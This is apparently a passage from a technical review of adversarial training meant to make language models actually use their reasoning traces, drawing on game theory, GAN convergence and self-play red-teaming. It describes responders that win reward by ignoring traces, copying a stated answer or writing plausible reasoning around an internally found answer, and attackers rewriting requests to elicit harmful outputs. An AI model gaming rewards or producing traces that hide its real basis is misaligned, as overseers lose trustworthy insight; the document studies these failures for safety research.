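An opposed generator still removes some dependence on artefacts. For example, a responder might follow the trace unless it contains a false equation, in which case it solves the problem afresh. This responder recovers from edits that contain a false equation but fails on clean edits, which don't, so the generator should switch to clean edits. But GASP's prompt tells the generator to include a false equation. A generator that obeys can't make clean edits, so training wouldn't remove the responder's reliance on false equations. However, the generator's reward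 gives it an incentive to ignore that instruction.

The choice of training questions affects how well the solver does. Li and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly in four out of four attempts. A question that the model solves 90% of the time passes this filter about 66% of the time, and one that it solves half the time passes about 6% of the time. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100% before filtering, the filter would raise the average from 50% to 83%, so a responder that ignored the trace could recover most of the time.

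Solving the question afresh can even work better than checking the trace. As an invented example, suppose a checker finds the planted error 70% of the time and then finishes correctly 95% of the time, so it recovers about 67% of the time. Ignoring the trace is clearly better on an easy question that the model solves 95% of the time unaided. Checking is better if the model solves the question only 20% of the time unaided but the undamaged part of the trace already contains the difficult step. Training that includes hard questions with good partial solutions would therefore favour reading the trace, but GASP's filter removes most of these questions.

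However, other parts of GASP's setup encourage the responder to check. Practising on repairs it wrote itself teaches it to fix the planted mistake. Each attempt also has a length limit, and repairing one step takes less text than starting again. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 92.8% on a test of finding and explaining the first wrong step in a solution, up from 15.4%, which suggests that it had learnt a good deal about checking. But a model could also do fairly well on that test by solving the problem itself and comparing the two solutions, so the result doesn't rule out solving afresh.

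The solver in the table also differs from a model that answers without reasoning. GASP's responder continues writing after the corrupted passage, so it can restart its reasoning in the text and depend on the new steps. An overseer would have little reason to object to that. But the recovery reward doesn't distinguish such a responder from one that works out the answer internally and writes something plausible around it.

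### What the generator can't change

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that an adversary can force a classifier to stop using cues that the adversary controls, at least in a simple game. The classifier sorts inputs into two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, by multiplying each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and taking the sign of the sum. Feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so its average is equally far from zero in both classes, on opposite sides. The adversary can add a shift $\delta_i$ of at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. It maximises, and the classifier minimises,

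$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises inputs that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, and the second keeps the weights small. A feature is *non-robust* if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, meaning the adversary can move its average to zero or past it.

The game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium contains the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.02. The largest shift would reverse the averages, and a new classifier could then use the feature with its sign flipped. At equilibrium the adversary shifts it by only 0.01, which makes both averages zero and the feature useless in either direction. Balcan and colleagues tested this on data with one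 dependable feature, which matched the class 70% of the time, and about 2,000 such weak features, which together were enough for perfect accuracy. A classifier trained by solving the game directly put little weight on the weak features and scored 70%, with or without an attack.

By analogy, the generator should make edit artefacts equally common in broken and sound traces. If real traces contain some false equations, keeping them out of the broken traces might overcorrect, because unusually tidy text would then become the artefact. The generators in CSR and GASP have only part of the control they would need, since they edit traces to break them. To make artefacts uninformative, a generator would also have to add harmless signs of editing to sound traces, and the responder would have to lose reward for reacting to them.

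The theorem also implies that a model trained for recovery could become more robust by depending less on its trace. GASP's generator can rewrite part of the trace but can't change the question, so the question is the most robust cue available. The counterpart of Balcan and colleagues' classifier would rely on the question and give little weight to any part of the trace that the generator could corrupt. The effect is limited in practice because GASP's generator rewrites only about a tenth of the trace, which leaves the rest reliable.

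Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for language models. The models aren't linear classifiers, and the words of an argument aren't independent once the answer is known. An edit changes words rather than shifting a number slightly, and one changed word can reverse what a trace implies. Balcan and colleagues assume that each player finds its best strategy, but they point out that neural networks trained by gradient methods may not. Their uniqueness result also relies on the players being opposed, and the shared-interest game above has more than one equilibrium.

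### Equilibria that leave most errors out

An opposed generator might also reach an equilibrium after finding only a few of the possible errors. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have a related problem. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial examples, usually images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training is supposed to end when the discriminator can only guess, but the artificial examples may still be less varied than the real ones.

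Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show that this doesn't follow. Take a random sample of $m$ real examples, and let the generator reproduce only those. A discriminator with $p$ parameters can't tell this limited collection from the full distribution by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$ if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

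Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ limits the size of the scores, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how abruptly the discriminator and its score can change. The proof uses the fact that a network of limited size has a limited number of meaningfully different settings. A large enough sample therefore gives nearly the same average score as the full distribution for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its size limits it.

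The researchers also prove that a mixture of roughly $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ generators can reach an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always guesses. The proof requires that a generator can come arbitrarily close to producing any single example. Without random choices, a game between single networks may have no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The result identifies a possible failure in perturbation training but doesn't predict that it will happen. For a responder with a billion parameters and a margin of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 billion, even before including the constant and the logarithm. That is a tiny share of all possible corrupted traces but far more than a handful of tricks. The assumption about single examples holds approximately for language models, which can learn to reproduce a given text, and their size is also limited.

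A GAN's generator has to imitate a target distribution, and the discriminator penalises any difference it can detect, whereas a perturbation generator has no target distribution of errors to cover. In the recovery game, conspicuous and clean edits both earn the full reward against a follower, so a generator that always makes conspicuous edits loses no reward by never trying clean ones. The incentive to cover many kinds of error is therefore weaker than in a GAN. Juneja and colleagues' judge of reasoning steps missed mainly errors that its generator rarely produced.

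Training several generators might help. Arora and colleagues trained a mixture of five generators and five discriminators on small colour photographs. The mixture scored 7.72 on a common measure of image quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair about five times as large. Some members tended to fall out of use, so the researchers added a term to the training objective to keep them active.

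### A guarantee that needs an adversary

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contains the strongest positive result. The system has three players. Arthur classifies an input from a small part of it, called a feature. Merlin chooses features that help Arthur, and Morgana chooses features to make him name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told who chose the feature, and he may answer "Don't know".

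Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Without Morgana, Merlin could use a code like the one in Yu and colleagues' game, showing the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a boat picture, which makes Arthur say "island". Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

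The guarantee uses two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. Arthur fails to identify the class from Merlin's feature at most a share $\varepsilon_c$ of the time, and Morgana makes him name the wrong class at most a share $\varepsilon_s$ of the time, in each class. The average precision of Merlin's features is the chance that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. It is at least

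$$1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}$$

$B$ measures how unequal the classes are in size and is 1 when they are equal. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed where both could use the same features. The constant $\kappa$ measures a correlation in which features cluster in a few inputs of one class but are spread over many inputs of the other.

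A low measured error rate against a weak adversary guarantees very little. With $\varepsilon_c$ = 5%, $\varepsilon_s$ = 2% and equal classes, the guaranteed precision is 93% if $\kappa/\alpha$ is 1, 78% if it is 10, and 44% if it is 50. The 44% guarantee is worthless because an uninformative feature would have a precision of 50%.

Wäldchen and colleagues explain $\kappa$ with pictures of fish and fruit. One class contains six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with all six fruits. The other class contains six pictures with a different fruit in each, and one with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so Arthur learns nothing about the class from seeing a particular fish. Yet the code "fish means the first class, fruit means the second" works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. The opponent in Yu and colleagues' game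 would also fail to prevent this code. Nobody can currently measure $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small, or that Merlin would struggle to find features that exploit it.

They also tested whether a system could hide the real basis of a decision. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men, and Merlin could show him one feature of each person. They penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without pressure from Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur could tell men from women using those features. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A much larger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from these records because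 both are strongly correlated with sex. When they left those features in, Merlin could use them instead.

This is close to what overseers want from a reasoning trace, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to language models in its present form:

- **Arthur sees only the feature.** A responder normally sees the question too, so a correct answer needn't come from the trace.
- **The feature is part of the input.** A model can write any trace it likes, including text that appears in no question. The chance that another input contains the same feature then has no clear meaning.
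- **There are two classes, and each input has one true class.** Most reasoning tasks have many possible answers. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, also restates the guarantees only for two classes.
- **Morgana is about as capable as Merlin.** This is the most realistic of the assumptions for systems like GASP, where one model plays both roles. But a fair comparison needs a helpful role with the same task as the adversary, and GASP has none.

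Even if all of these held, the guarantee would cover only how informative the text is, not whether it contains reasoning. A trace that read only "the answer is 14" would be perfectly informative but contain no reasoning.

Arthur's option to answer "Don't know" to Morgana without penalty could still be useful. A responder rewarded for changing its answer has to choose another answer even when a broken trace supports none. The Critic-Discernment Game already has another part of the framework, since its prover isn't told whether a critic is helpful or misleading. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which the protection fails if Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together, because he and Merlin can then agree on a code that Morgana can't disrupt.

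## When paired training converges and when it cycles

The previous section assumed that training reaches an equilibrium, but often it doesn't. Two players that keep improving against each other can circle an equilibrium indefinitely or move steadily away from it. Most of the theory on this comes from research on GANs, and only part of it applies to language models.

### The GAN objective

In a GAN, the discriminator $D$ gives each image $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of being real, and the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The two networks play

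$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this value by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. At the ideal equilibrium, generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. The value is then 2 ln(1/2), or about −1.39. GASP has the same structure, with the responder's success rate as the value.

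Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the GAN game converges if training can adjust both players' behaviour directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and a change that improves the output for one input also alters it for others. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for convergence then don't hold. Training can also fail to converge in a game with only two numbers, so the complexity of networks isn't the only obstacle.

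### Two numbers that circle their solution

Let the payoff be $f(x,y) = xy$. One player chooses $x$ to minimize the payoff, and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because if either number is not zero, the player who controls the other number can gain by changing it.

Suppose both players follow their own gradient at the same time with a step size of 0.1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

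From (1, 0) they move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and so on round the origin, with a full circle taking about 63 steps. The squared distance from the solution after a step is

$$(x - 0.1y)^2 + (y + 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by about 1.005, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times its starting value. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2019) proves the same kind of growth for games of this form with many variables. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. With a step of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to travel about as far round the circle, and they still end up 5% further out than they started.

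If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, they stay on a closed orbit. To move inward, a player has to anticipate where the other is going. The *extragradient* method does this by taking a trial step, measuring the gradients there and applying them from the starting point:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,(y_t + 0.1\,x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,(x_t - 0.1\,y_t)$$

This multiplies the distance by about 0.995 per step. *Optimistic* updates get a similar effect without the trial step. Each player doubles its current gradient step and subtracts the previous one, in effect assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues prove in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) that these updates bring the players themselves to an equilibrium in games like this one, where ordinary simultaneous steps diverge.

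| Method, step 0.1 | Distance from the solution after 100 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic updates | 0.61 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated this game in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration* and saw the same three behaviours: divergence, a closed orbit and convergence. With the payoff $3x^2 + y^2 + 4xy$, the results were reversed. Ordinary steps converged to the origin, and a predictive method that had worked on $xy$ diverged. But the origin isn't an equilibrium of this second game. When $x$ is 0 the payoff is $y^2$, so the player who controls $y$ and wants a high payoff gains by moving in either direction. A stable training curve therefore doesn't prove that the players have reached an equilibrium.

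### Penalties that pull the players inward

The other common remedy is a penalty for large values. Adding $\frac{\alpha}{2}x^2 - \frac{\alpha}{2}y^2$ to the payoff costs each player more the further it is from zero. A simultaneous step then multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.1\alpha)^2 + 0.01}$$

This falls below 1 once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.05, and the spiral turns inward. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61, the same as with extragradient.

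In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a very simple GAN trained on small colour photographs. Its generator only shifted random noise, and its discriminator was a single layer. Simultaneous steps spiralled outward, alternating steps settled into a cycle, and extragradient converged. The researchers then added a quadratic penalty to training with simultaneous steps and increased its weight. The outward spiral first became a stable cycle, which shrank as the weight increased and collapsed to a point when the weight was between 0.4 and 0.6.

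Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, explain the circling with a GAN that has one parameter per network, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data are at 0. The generator puts all its output at one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator scores a number $x$ as $\psi x$. If $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator learns a slope that pushes the generator back towards 0. The slope keeps steepening until the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0, and the process repeats from the other side. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, so the two parameters circle the solution without getting closer to it. With simultaneous steps of finite size, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ grows at any learning rate.

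At the solution, nothing in training pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope. The equilibrium in which a responder follows every trace has a similar weakness, because nothing there pushes the generator to keep making clean edits.

A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ gives the discriminator that reason. With the standard GAN loss, the two numbers that govern motion near the solution are

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

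For any positive $\gamma$, the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the players approach the solution if they start near it and take small enough steps. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. But the penalty has to pull the slope towards zero. In Mescheder and colleagues' example, training kept cycling with a popular alternative penalty that pulls the slope towards one. This probably explains why Daskalakis and colleagues found that such a penalty narrowed the cycle in their toy example without removing it.

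Penalties of this kind have since made large GANs much easier to train. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined two of them with a discriminator that scores each generated image relative to a real one. They tested the combination on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Discriminator's comparison | Penalty on the slope | Kinds of image the generator produced |
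|---|---|---|
| Generated relative to real | at real and generated images | 1,000 |
| Each image alone | at real and generated images | 693 |
| Generated relative to real | at real images only | training diverged |
| Each image alone | at real images only | training diverged |

The third row shows the limits of the proofs, which establish that a penalty at real images is enough for convergence if training starts near the solution. In practice, it doesn't start there. The second row is more worrying for perturbation training, because a game can be stable while the generator leaves out about 30% of what it should produce. Stability and coverage needed separate fixes, and the coverage fix requires real images for the generator to imitate. A perturbation generator has no such images.

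### Averages that settle while the players keep moving

In the first section's matching game, the generator either alters a number or drops a condition, and the responder can check for only one of these. Suppose that in every round each player chooses its best response to the other's previous move:

| Round | Generator | Responder checks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alters a number | numbers | responder |
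| 2 | drops a condition | numbers | generator |
| 3 | drops a condition | conditions | responder |
| 4 | alters a number | conditions | generator |
| 5 | alters a number | numbers | responder |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so play never settles. Yet over each cycle both players choose each option half the time, which is the equilibrium. Game theorists call the players' average behaviour over training the *average iterate* and their behaviour when training stops the *last iterate*. Here the average iterate is at the equilibrium, but in the last iterate the model checks for only one trick. A new generator that learns which trick the model checks for can win every time.

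This is the $xy$ game again. Let the generator alter a number with probability $\frac12 + x$ and the responder check numbers with probability $\frac12 + y$. The responder's chance of winning is

$$\left(\tfrac12 + x\right)\left(\tfrac12 + y\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - x\right)\left(\tfrac12 - y\right) = \tfrac12 + 2xy$$

Players who adjust their probabilities by simultaneous gradient steps therefore spiral outward until one of them hits 0 or 1.

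Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning*, explain that many standard learning methods guarantee only that the average of play approaches an equilibrium in a zero-sum game. One is fictitious play, from the early 1950s, in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. Another is multiplicative weights, which makes options more likely the better they have done. Under multiplicative weights, the averages converge, but actual play cycles towards the extremes, where a player almost always chooses the same option. Lei and colleagues prove that an optimistic version of this method makes the last iterate converge as well, if the players start near the equilibrium and the payoff has a suitable shape.

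The difference matters because developers normally release the last iterate. A developer could instead use the average by keeping every saved version of the responder and picking one at random for each question. In the matching game, this would win half the time against any generator. Averaging the saved versions' weights would leave only one model to run, but that model may not behave like a random choice among them. Daskalakis and colleagues reject weight averaging for deep networks because the guarantee for averages assumes a simple shape that these games don't have.

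A real responder is less limited than the one in the matching game. It may be able to check for both tricks, in which case it doesn't have to choose between them. But it could still forget how to handle one trick while it trains on the other.

### Responding to the last move

In the game that Balcan and colleagues study, described in the previous section, every equilibrium contains the same robust classifier. They also prove that the usual form of adversarial training can fail to find it. In each round of this training, the adversary makes the strongest attack on the current classifier, and the classifier then trains fully on the attacked data.

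In the earlier example, a weak feature averages 0.01 in the positive class, and the adversary can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves its average to −0.01. The retrained classifier gives it a negative weight, so the adversary shifts it the other way, to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. The strongest attack always shifts the feature further than the equilibrium attack does, which leaves a new signal for the classifier to exploit. With enough such features, the weights never converge.

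In the researchers' synthetic data, the classifier trained this way classified every unattacked example correctly but had no resistance to attack. They also trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, about 20% of the alternately trained classifier's answers withstood attack, compared with about 80% for one trained by solving the game directly. The two methods did about equally well with one gradient step per round, but alternating training's accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points with two steps and by nearly 20 with three.

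This seems to conflict with a result on Wasserstein GANs, a variant with a different objective. Mescheder and colleagues note that these converge if the discriminator trains to its optimum before every generator update, but not in general if it gets a fixed number of updates. Full training probably helps in one case and hurts in the other because a different player is doing it. When a player takes one small step against an opponent that always plays its best response, the step improves the player's worst case, but when the player trains fully against one fixed attack, it overshoots.

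For perturbation training, this suggests training the generator nearly to its best response before each small update to the responder. That would take a lot of compute with language models, and none of the systems described so far does it. GASP gives both roles the same number of updates. SPC is closer to the arrangement that failed for Balcan and colleagues, since its critic trains on a whole batch of games before the opponent changes. However, they studied a linear classifier and an adversary that can calculate the strongest attack exactly, so their result suggests a risk for SPC but doesn't show that it will fail.

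No efficient method is likely to work for every game. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is PPAD-hard even to find a point where neither player can gain much by a small move. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had proved a similar result in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), but only for games in which one player's choice restricts the other's, whereas the 2026 proof covers players who choose independently. Both are worst-case results, so particular games may still be easy to solve.

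Bernasconi and Castiglioni also point out that games generally have no quantity that both players' updates improve. When a single model trains on a fixed loss, by contrast, the loss measures progress, and small enough steps reduce it. In a game, a responder that keeps winning half the time may be at equilibrium, halfway through a cycle, or improving as fast as its opponent, and its training curve looks much the same in all three cases.

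### What changes with language models

The matching game applies most directly to language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the texts it might write, and the responder's success rate is an average over what both players write. If the players could set these probabilities freely, they would be playing a matching game with very many options. The circling therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to images.

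The penalties on the discriminator's slope can't be applied to text in the same form, because they limit how much the score changes when an image changes slightly, and a word can't be changed by a similarly small amount. A GAN's generator also uses that slope to learn how to alter each pixel, whereas a perturbation generator learns by policy gradient, trying whole edits and making the successful ones more likely.

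Policy gradients are noisy estimates, which weakens some of the remedies. An optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the two gradients have independent errors of equal size, the combination has five times the variance of a single gradient. In Daskalakis and colleagues' simulations, optimistic updates still worked with noisy gradients as long as each batch was reasonably large.

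Training on sampled texts can also fail in a way that the $xy$ game can't. Suppose the responder always checks numbers and the generator always drops a condition. With exact gradients on the probabilities, the responder would start moving towards checking conditions. But a language model that never tries checking conditions learns nothing, like GASP's responder when all its attempts fail, so the pair can stall at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

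**Shared weights.** The theorems above give each player its own parameters, whereas GASP trains one set of weights for both roles, so an update that improves the generator can also change the responder. Comparing rewards with an average over both roles can cause a practical problem. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the responder wins 80% of games. The average reward over both roles is 0.5. Relative to that average, the responder's attempts score +0.3 on average and the generator's score −0.3, so training reinforces the responder's ordinary text and discourages the generator's, whatever its quality.

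*SPIRAL* (2025) trains one language model to play both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, and avoids this problem by comparing each reward with the average for the same role. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, similarly found it critical to normalise each role's learning signal separately.

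SPC and the Critic-Discernment Game each trained for two rounds, but the best-response cycle in the matching game takes four. A developer who sees no cycling in such a short run has very little evidence about whether the players would converge.

**Penalties towards a reference model.** Most reinforcement learning for language models already includes the penalty most similar to the quadratic one. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. It should damp cycles, but it also changes the point where training converges.

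In the matching game, suppose the generator's reference model alters numbers 90% of the time, the responder's reference model checks for each trick equally often, and both players pay a quadratic penalty of weight 1 for moving away from their reference. With the payoff $\frac12 + 2xy$, play settles at a stable point where the generator alters numbers 58% of the time and the responder checks them 66% of the time. But a new generator without the penalty could win 66% of games instead of 50% by always dropping a condition, because the responder has partly adapted to the reference model its opponent started from.

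### What happens when language models play each other

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about their system, Self-RedTeam, that depends on convergence. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites a request to get a harmful answer, and a defender, which responds. A reward model scores the response, and a plain refusal gets zero. At an equilibrium, every response scores at least zero. The defender could always refuse, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, so the pair wouldn't have been at equilibrium.

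The theorem doesn't cover a defender that hasn't reached equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is hard in practice. Their training also rewards correct formatting and keeping the original request's intent, so the players aren't strictly opposed. Still, across 14 safety benchmarks, self-play lowered the rate of successful attacks by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. This shows that the method makes models safer, but models can become safer without the training converging.

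In these experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender began with varied attacks and converged on a few kinds, such as requests framed as disinformation campaigns. Attacks from self-play, where the defender also adapts, were 17.8% more varied in meaning.

By contrast, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), attacks became less varied as the attacker and defender trained together. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judges which succeed. Each round updates the attacker twice and then the defender once. A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), examines possible causes, including the defender's adaptation and training that reinforces a few winning attacks, and finds that halving the learning rate prevents the loss of variety. An adapting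 opponent evidently doesn't guarantee varied attacks, and the size of the updates may matter as much as the design of the game. Self-RedTeam also differs from these studies in several other ways, such as using one model for both roles, so comparing them doesn't isolate what caused the different results.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) provides the clearest sign of unsettled play. In it, a language model learns a repeated game between a hider and a seeker. In one run, the model collected games against a frozen copy of itself and then trained for 300 updates. Afterward, it won about 27 points per match against a simple rule that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, but lost 10 to 12 points per match against GPT-5.4, a much stronger opponent. A high score against a predictable opponent was therefore a poor guide to play against a capable one. The model's results also didn't improve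 steadily over the six saved versions tested, so the last version was not necessarily the best.

In a later experiment, the model trained against an earlier version of itself. After every 75 updates, the current version became the new opponent, three times in all. When the model played itself at the start, the seeker won by 6.8 points on average. By the end, the seeker won by 17, even though the reward included a weight for imbalance between the roles. SPC's second round had a similar problem once its critic had become too strong for its generator. In both cases one side pulled ahead, whereas in the $xy$ game both players keep moving in a cycle. With language models, one side pulling ahead may be the more common problem, at least in runs this short.

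### Bringing back old opponents

A responder that trains only against the newest generator may forget how to handle earlier ones. The usual remedy is to save earlier versions of the opponent and use them in some training games. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which trains agents for video games, describes a second benefit. If training draws a saved opponent at the start of each game and keeps it fixed until the end, the learner no longer faces an opponent that changes with every update. The method resembles fictitious play, with extra weight on recent opponents.

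In the matching game, a pool with equal numbers of both tricks would give a responder a reason to check for both, if it could learn to. A responder that can check for only one trick would do equally well checking for either, so the pool wouldn't make it choose at random. As the pool grows, each new opponent changes the mixture less, which slows any cycle.

*CoER* (2026) applies the idea to language models that defend against malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. Its attacker first learns from successful attacks by two stronger models. The attacker and defender then each train against both current and past opponents, and retained attackers later help find the defender's remaining weaknesses. The Critic-Discernment Game uses a simpler method, adding the first round's data to the second round's.

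A growing set of past opponents can also push players towards more general strategies. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory, and each new program has to beat earlier ones. The language model stays fixed. Over many rounds, separate runs moved towards the same general-purpose strategy. Similar convergence would be encouraging in a responder, because genuine dependence requires one general way of handling errors, but it would be a drawback in a generator, because the responder needs to meet many kinds of error.

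The right amount of training against old opponents isn't obvious. *ShuttleArena* (2026) trains simulated badminton players and at first heavily favours recent opponents. Progress levelled off at around 3 million steps, possibly because the players had overfitted to the newest style, so the researchers continued with a broader mix of past opponents. But in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learning a card game did slightly better when trained against their current selves than against saved versions, by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three evaluations with the same learning algorithm. The paper attributes this to old opponents adding variety but putting less pressure on the agent's current weaknesses.

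That result shows that replay can have a drawback, but it isn't conclusive for perturbation training, because a player can do well on average against a given set of opponents and still have a weakness that a dedicated opponent would find. A pool also contains only errors that earlier generators found, so it can stop a responder from forgetting how to handle those errors but can't prepare it for a kind that no generator has yet produced.

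## How both models can score well without the reasoning being used

A responder can meet its training target without using the reasoning while the generator earns its full reward. The spotter in the small game earlier did this, and real models have more ways to do it. Researchers have measured two shortcuts in language models that read altered text: copying an answer that the trace states, and reacting to signs of editing. Those models weren't trained against a generator, so the results show only that the shortcuts are available. The evidence for other shortcuts comes from image models and text classifiers, much of it from before 2021, and applies to reasoning traces only by analogy.

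### Copying the stated answer

Many benchmark traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A responder can copy that number and ignore the reasoning before it. If the generator changes the number, the responder's answer changes too. Under a scheme like CSR's, both models then earn their reward.

Garcia measured how much of a corruption test's result can come from the line that states the answer. The test corrupts a third of the steps at a time by swapping operators and adding one to numbers, so a corrupted last line states a wrong answer. On GSM8K, corrupting the last third lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. When Garcia removed only the sentence that states the answer and repeated the test, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The 76-point drop is therefore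 weak evidence that the important calculation happens at the end.

The model needed the trace in the original test, but mainly for its last line. When it was given the question alone and asked for an immediate answer, it was right only 6% of the time.

A second experiment varied the working and the last line separately. Each cell gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Working | Last line correct | Last line wrong |
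|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | corrupted | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | corrupted | 99% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the last line matters far more than the working, and puts the effect of the working at 1 to 5 points. But those figures come from cases where the last line is correct, so the model can get the answer without the working. When the last line is wrong, correct working raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. The models therefore do use the working to some extent, but a test that leaves the correct answer in place can't detect this.

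The conflicting-answer test from the first section, where only the last line is wrong, gave similar results on more questions. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 63% of the time, even though it could often do the calculation, answering 58% of questions correctly when the trace had no answer line. The position of the wrong answer mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it 59% of the time when it was the last step, but 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question.

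Small models also behave differently when they write a trace than when they read one. Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter model after each step and asked for its answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% after a full trace. The model apparently works towards its answer step by step when it writes, but takes the stated answer when it reads a finished trace. It took the stated answer about as often when it had written the trace itself.

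Some comparisons at other model sizes are less clean. When the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line, a 7-billion-parameter model got the sign wrong in 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral replacement, its accuracy before any corruption still fell from 61% to 27%, so the main comparison at that size uses only 76 questions.

CSR is more vulnerable to this shortcut than GASP because CSR's editor tends to make late edits, and several of Garcia's models about the size of CSR's main responder still often followed a wrong last line. GASP's cut traces usually contain no final answer to copy, and copying a wrong number would reduce the reward.

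### Reacting to the edit

A corrupted passage usually differs from what the responder would have written, and language models already respond to that difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models the same 20 prompts and let each model read all the replies. They measured each model's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at around 70 billion.

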